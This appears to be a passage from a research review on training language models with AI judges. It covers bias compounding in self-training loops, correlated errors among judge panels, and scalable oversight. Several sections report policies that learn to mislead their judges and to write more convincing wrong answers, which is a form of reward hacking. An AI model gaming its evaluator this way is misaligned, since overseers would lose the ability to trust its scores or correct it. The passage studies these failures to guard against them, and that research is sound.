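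When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the highly rated policies had earned their scores by misleading the judges, including the reference judge. The scores are therefore a weaker argument for judges that reason than they first appear. GPT-4.1 had the same weakness as gpt-oss-120b. It was the judge for the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, where the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

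The reference judge could expose the policies in the first four rows of the table because it did not share the weaknesses they exploited. The distilled judges had learned to reason as the reference judge does, and they probably acquired its weaknesses too. A policy that found those weaknesses fooled both the distilled judge and the reference judge. High agreement between a training judge and an evaluating judge is reassuring only if the two make different mistakes, and an overall agreement score does not measure that.

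A defender of AI feedback could fairly object that Liu and colleagues trained small policies against a single judge for far longer than was useful. The policies trained on non-reasoning judges improved before they deteriorated, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have kept the benefit. The early improvement also makes the results compatible with Lee's. But finding the peak requires a measure of quality other than the training judge. Human ratings provided one in the early experiments. In Liu's study, the reference judge did not, and people discovered this only by reading the answers.

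### Correcting one bias can feed another

If a judge gives long answers higher scores, an obvious remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, training Llama-3.2-3B against an existing reward model with four runs at each penalty strength. At the strongest setting, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the trained model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty was responsible.

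This is probably because expressing doubt takes words. A policy penalized for length can drop its qualifications, and reward models already tend to give higher scores to a confident tone. In the log-odds model of a judge, the penalty offsets the length term but not the style term, so training shifts the policy toward style as a source of reward.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no static benchmark can reliably detect this. Their argument starts from a standard result about training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum,

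probability of an answer after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The effect of editing the reward therefore depends on what the starting model tends to write. If its short answers are mostly overconfident, a length penalty will promote overconfidence. If they are mostly careful, it won't. A benchmark with fixed answers contains no information about this. The researchers constructed four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same benchmark results, in which only the starting model differed. In one case the correction worked cleanly. In the others it worked but increased another bias, replaced one bias with another, or removed something useful. Even a benchmark that knew the true quality of every answer could not tell the four apart.

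Comparing the policies trained with and without the correction can distinguish a clean success from a correction that shifts bias elsewhere, but only if someone measures true quality and the other biases as well as the target bias. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. Twelve showed that the trained policy had improved but did not check whether other biases had grown. The corrections may still have succeeded, and even one that shifts some bias elsewhere may be worth having. The experiment used a trained reward model instead of a prompted LLM judge, although the proof covers any method that gives answers a numerical score.

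### What developers do in 2026

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using a program to check answers when possible, as with mathematics or code. For everything else, Liu and colleagues say that human or AI feedback is still the main way to train models.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Indian company Gnani.AI, describes in detail the practical difficulties of training a model on a judge's verdicts. The team trained its released model with rewards that a program could check. In a separate, unreleased experiment, it trained a 26-billion-parameter judge for open-ended answers in Indian languages and then optimised a policy against it. The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, a static benchmark, while a 235-billion-parameter rival scored 87.3. The judge had learned from another model's preference labels, and nobody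 had checked it against the preferences of people who speak Indian languages.

They dealt with position bias using few calls to the judge. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls, or 240 with both orders. The researchers instead arranged the answers in a ring and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which took 16 calls. Every answer appears first once and second once, so any fixed bonus for position cancels. Saving calls matters because pairwise judging made training about six times slower in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The drawback of a ring is that an answer's ranking may depend on which two answers are next to it.

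The length of the policy's reasoning was harder to control. It began to drift because the judge saw only the final answers. Raj and colleagues first gave a bonus to the shortest reasoning, and its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores went up. They then rewarded reasoning close to a target length, which still shortened it by 60% and lowered the policy's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The version they adopted penalises only reasoning that exceeds a generous limit, so the policy gains nothing by shortening its reasoning below that limit.

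Training on the judge's verdicts raised the policy's score by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, the programming benchmark, and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. These gains are better evidence of improvement than a higher score from the judge would be, because neither benchmark depends on the judge's opinion. But the policy lost 24 to 38 points on tasks that ask for a short phrase copied from a passage. It still found the phrase about as often, but now put it in a full sentence. On translation into English, the share of answers written in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, often because the policy copied the original text.

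The researchers tried to limit such damage by having programs check the answers to 30% of the prompts. Many of those prompts were so easy or so hard that all 16 answers received the same mark, which gives the policy nothing to learn from, so the effective share fell to about 20%. Training the policy to match the word probabilities of its own earlier version worked better. It recovered 81% of the losses and kept most of the gains in code and mathematics, but lowered scores by a few points on following instructions and on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages.

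## Repeated self-training and the oversight of stronger models

In the training experiments so far, the judge stayed the same while the policy changed. In a self-training loop, a model trains on its own verdicts, and the trained model then judges the next round. Sceptics of AI feedback worry that bias compounds, because each round moves the policy towards the judge's preferences and the next judge then has those preferences more strongly. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that self-rewarding training amplifies self-preference. It cites *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which found that models became more biased towards their own answers as they criticised and refined them, even though the answers became more fluent. Refining an answer does not change the model, so this is only indirect evidence about training.

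Bias can build up even if the judge never changes. Lamparth and colleagues used a formula in which training multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward / β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose a judge gives long answers an extra reward of 0.5β, and half of the policy's answers are long. One round multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 1.65. If each round penalizes drift from the previous round's policy, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 62%, then 73%, then 82%. If every round penalizes drift from the original model instead, the share stays at 62% after the first round.

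The drift would accelerate only if each new judge favored length more than the last and nothing outside the loop could correct it. There is little evidence on whether judges inherit bias in this way. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) measured self-preference in two Llama models before and after fine-tuning. The scores started at 0.26 and 0.24, where zero means no preference, and fell with every kind of training data, most of all with human data. This shows that a trained model need not inherit self-preference in full. However, the models learned from example texts rather than a judge's verdicts, so RLAIF may not have the same effect.

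### When a feedback loop stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out a condition under which bias stays bounded. Their loop has no judge. A model learns from human-labelled examples and labels new ones, and the next model trains on the enlarged dataset. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k with model labels. They call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of the resulting model differs from the bias of its training data by at most a small error, δ. They proved that, however many rounds there are,

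total amplification of bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

A simplified argument shows where the formula comes from. After many rounds, a fraction k/(m + k) of the data has model labels. If those labels have an excess bias of b, the whole dataset has an excess bias of b × k/(m + k), and the next model adds at most δ. The bias stops growing when b = b × k/(m + k) + δ, which gives b = δ(m + k)/m. With δ = 0.02 and equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit is 0.04. With nine model labels for each human one, it is 0.20. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit, although the bias does not necessarily grow.

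Whether δ is small depends on how the model chooses its labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the likeliest label would label everyone a nurse, while one that samples labels in proportion to the training data would keep the share of nurses at two thirds, so the bias wouldn't grow. Reinforcement learning is more like always picking the likeliest label, since it is designed to make the answers a judge prefers more common. The theorem is a good argument for adding fresh human data, but it offers little reassurance about training loops that don't add any.

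A loop of this kind can increase one bias and reduce another. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on news articles and then, for three rounds, on its own continuations of articles. They increased the share of right-leaning articles each round to imitate a service that loses the users it serves badly. On a balanced test set, the share of right-leaning continuations rose from 0.56 to 0.71. The share rose only to 0.60 when they used real articles in the same changing mix, so most of the rise came from training on the model's own text. It rose to 0.65 when they retrained the base model each round instead of continuing from the previous round's model.

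In mathematics, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems shrank, but overall accuracy also fell, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement. No judge selected the training text in these runs, so bias can drift without one. When Wang and colleagues scored several continuations and kept the best, with extra weight for the disadvantaged group, political bias grew more slowly. Selection can therefore work against drift if the scoring rule targets it.

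### Self-rewarding models

The best-known hopeful result comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), in which a model repeatedly scored its own answers and trained on preferences built from those scores. The paper reported that the model became better at both judging and writing, contrary to the compounding argument. But its answers also grew longer from round to round, so some of the apparent progress in writing may have been due to verbosity bias.

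Later researchers built length control into the training loop. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-8B compare its own answers in pairs, with half the comparisons in each order. A win counts only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and it is weighted by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A 110-word answer that beats a 100-word one counts as 0.91 of a win, while a 90-word answer that beats a 100-word one counts as 1.11 wins.

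This raised the model's length-corrected win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge. The uncorrected rate was 69.9%, so longer answers probably still helped. Ou and colleagues also re-ran the self-rewarding method without the supervised training that normally comes first, and the model ended at 51.3%, slightly below the untrained model.

SERL also trains the judge by rewarding verdicts that agree with the overall ranking its own verdicts produce. This makes the judge more consistent, but a judge that consistently prefers a bad style would earn the same reward. The evaluations relied on LLM judges, so the results can't rule out that the trained judge has such a preference.

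### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used an outside check on the answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without access to the correct solutions. It then trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. A separate program compared the final answers with the true ones, but its results were not given to the judge or used in training.

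GSM8K is easy for modern models, so Zhou made the policy answer in a rigid format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy as low as it would be on problems near the limit of its ability. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on the 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the pass rate showed no such inflation and accuracy rose by about 0.03, so the judge's verdicts were responsible for the inflation.

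The size of the gap follows from the judge's two error rates. Let EM be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR the share of right answers it rejects. The judge passes right answers at a rate of 1 − FNR and wrong ones at a rate of FPR, so

pass rate = EM × (1 − FNR) + (1 − EM) × FPR

Subtracting EM from both sides gives

gap = (1 − EM) × FPR − EM × FNR

With EM at 0.2, FNR at 0.04 and FPR at 0.65, the gap is 0.8 × 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.51. If FPR rises to 0.90 and nothing else changes, the gap becomes 0.71. It can never exceed 1 − EM, because the judge cannot accept more wrong answers than the policy writes. An accurate policy is therefore less exposed:

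| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, harder version of GSM8K, with reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 | not reported |

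An unreliable judge can still show a small gap when there are few wrong answers. The third row had few, but the judge accepted more than half of them. Such a judge is a poor safeguard on a task where a rare mistake has serious consequences.

These results support only part of the compounding argument. When Zhou showed the answers to the original, untrained judge, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after. The policy had learned to write more convincing mistakes, even though the judge's preferences had not got worse. The wrong answers it accepted also became shorter, so verbosity bias does not explain the increase. Over five rounds, the pass rate levelled off near 0.9 while accuracy hardly moved. The judge was nearly useless by the time the bias stopped compounding.

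The outcome also varies between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the gap widened in three of five runs, from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63, but not in the other two. Zhou's main experiment covers one easy subject and an artificial handicap, which limits how far it generalises. But the same effect appeared in programming, without a handicap or training, when Qwen3-1.7B judged 16 of its own programs for each problem and its verdicts decided which one to keep. The gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests barely changed.

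### Confident mistakes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, compared several ways for a model to reward itself. Some of these methods use no judge. The model answers a question 16 times, and the most common answer counts as right. This works if the majority is right. But suppose ten answers agree on a wrong result, four are correct and two give other wrong results. Majority voting rewards the ten and rejects the four, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong. The more confident the model is in the mistake, the more strongly training reinforces it. In the paper's controlled test with artificial errors, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

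They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% |
| The model's own verdicts as a judge | 13.4% |
| Majority vote among its own answers | 33.0% |
| Pooled answers from two policies | 37.5% |
| Correct labels | 38.9% |

Training on its own verdicts cut the model's accuracy by almost half, but the same model improved when it rewarded itself by majority vote, so self-training can work. The best label-free method pooled the answers of two policies, each trained on a different share of the questions, and gave less credit where the policies disagreed. It came within 1.4 points of training on correct labels.

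### Whether judges make the same mistakes

A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and the same is true when one AI oversees another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

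CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more often than they would if their errors were independent. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, not just their top choices.

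In one study, nine LLM judges marked many other models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, because good models tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). So using a different model as the judge, instead of having a model judge its own answers, doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

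Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, AI overseers will become less independent of the models they oversee as people come to rely on them more. More hopefully, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more on tasks where the two models differed more, which suggests that a weak supervisor can still contribute something the student lacks.

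Work from 2026 shows how little a panel of judges may add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At this correlation, adding more judges could never make the panel worth more than 2.6 votes. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three datasets. The "correct" label in this test was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people reject. But the panel was also worth only two votes on RewardBench, the benchmark for reward models.

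Other panels do somewhat better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. By the same formula, they are worth about 3.5 independent votes. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different type of automated judge, though disagreement among the human raters may explain some of this correlation.

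A more capable judge can catch errors that the policy cannot, but its advantage depends on how much more capable it is. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers written with and without a user's feedback. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly preferred the version with feedback 81% of the time, while Qwen3-8B did so 68% of the time. When the stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 55% of the time, no better than Gemini 3 Flash judging its own work.

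Optimising against a judge makes the errors it shares with other judges more dangerous. Zhou showed the trained policy's wrong answers to judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. Before training, they accepted 44% of wrong answers. After training, they accepted 65% on average across three runs, and 55% in the run with the lowest rate. The policy had trained against only the Qwen judge, but its wrong answers convinced the other two as well. The policies in Liu and colleagues' study also misled more than one judge. When Zhou used the three-judge panel as the reward instead, the panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen model not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

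### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%. Only telling it to solve the problem itself and reject doubtful answers left that share at 71.9%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases. It could solve 93% of the problems, so it could have caught the mistakes but had been accepting the policy's answer instead.

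Having the judge solve the problem without seeing the policy's answer worked equally well. When used as a training reward, this method produced no false positives among about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, so the method prevented reward hacking but did not teach the policy any mathematics. Pooling may also have helped in Tan's experiment and failed in Zhou's because Tan's policies each solved the problem, whereas Zhou's panel judged a solution it had been shown.

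The remedy helps much less when the judge can't solve the task. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can be no higher than its own error rate. That limit is 7% for a judge that solves 93% of the problems and 70% for one that solves 30%. The actual rate depends on how often the judge and the policy make the same mistakes. In Zhou's programming test, answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

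A weak judge would also reject correct answers that it could not reach itself. If it solves 30% of the problems, it will reject most of the correct solutions from a policy that solves 80%, and training would then discourage the policy from solving problems that the judge cannot. This is a serious limitation for scalable oversight, which depends on the hope that checking an answer is easier than finding it. The remedy gives up that advantage by requiring the judge to find the answer itself. It also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which essays and research plans don't have. Zhou suggests that judges could instead commit to a rubric or write tests in advance, but has not tried this.

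### Human review and debate

This limitation strengthens the case for having people review the subjects a judge is weak in, as Chen and colleagues propose. They also suggest testing a judge's own ability in a field before using it there, and giving each case to the model strongest in its field. The same tests would show where a judge can safely use Zhou's remedy. But the policy may be better at some tasks than every available judge. People may find those tasks hard too, so human review may not settle these cases even if it goes to the right ones.

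Debate is meant for such cases, because the judge weighs two opposing arguments instead of solving the problem alone. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and found that debate worked better for weak judges supervising stronger models. Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline, since nobody challenges a consultant who argues for the wrong answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) later found that training models to win debates against copies of themselves improved the judge's accuracy.

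Zhou describes the self-play experiments as closer to consultancy than to debate, and does not test debate. In a debate, an opponent could point out a convincing mistake that the judge would otherwise accept. But the opponent would have to find the mistake, which is harder if it tends to make the same one itself, and the judge would have to believe the objection over a persuasive defence.
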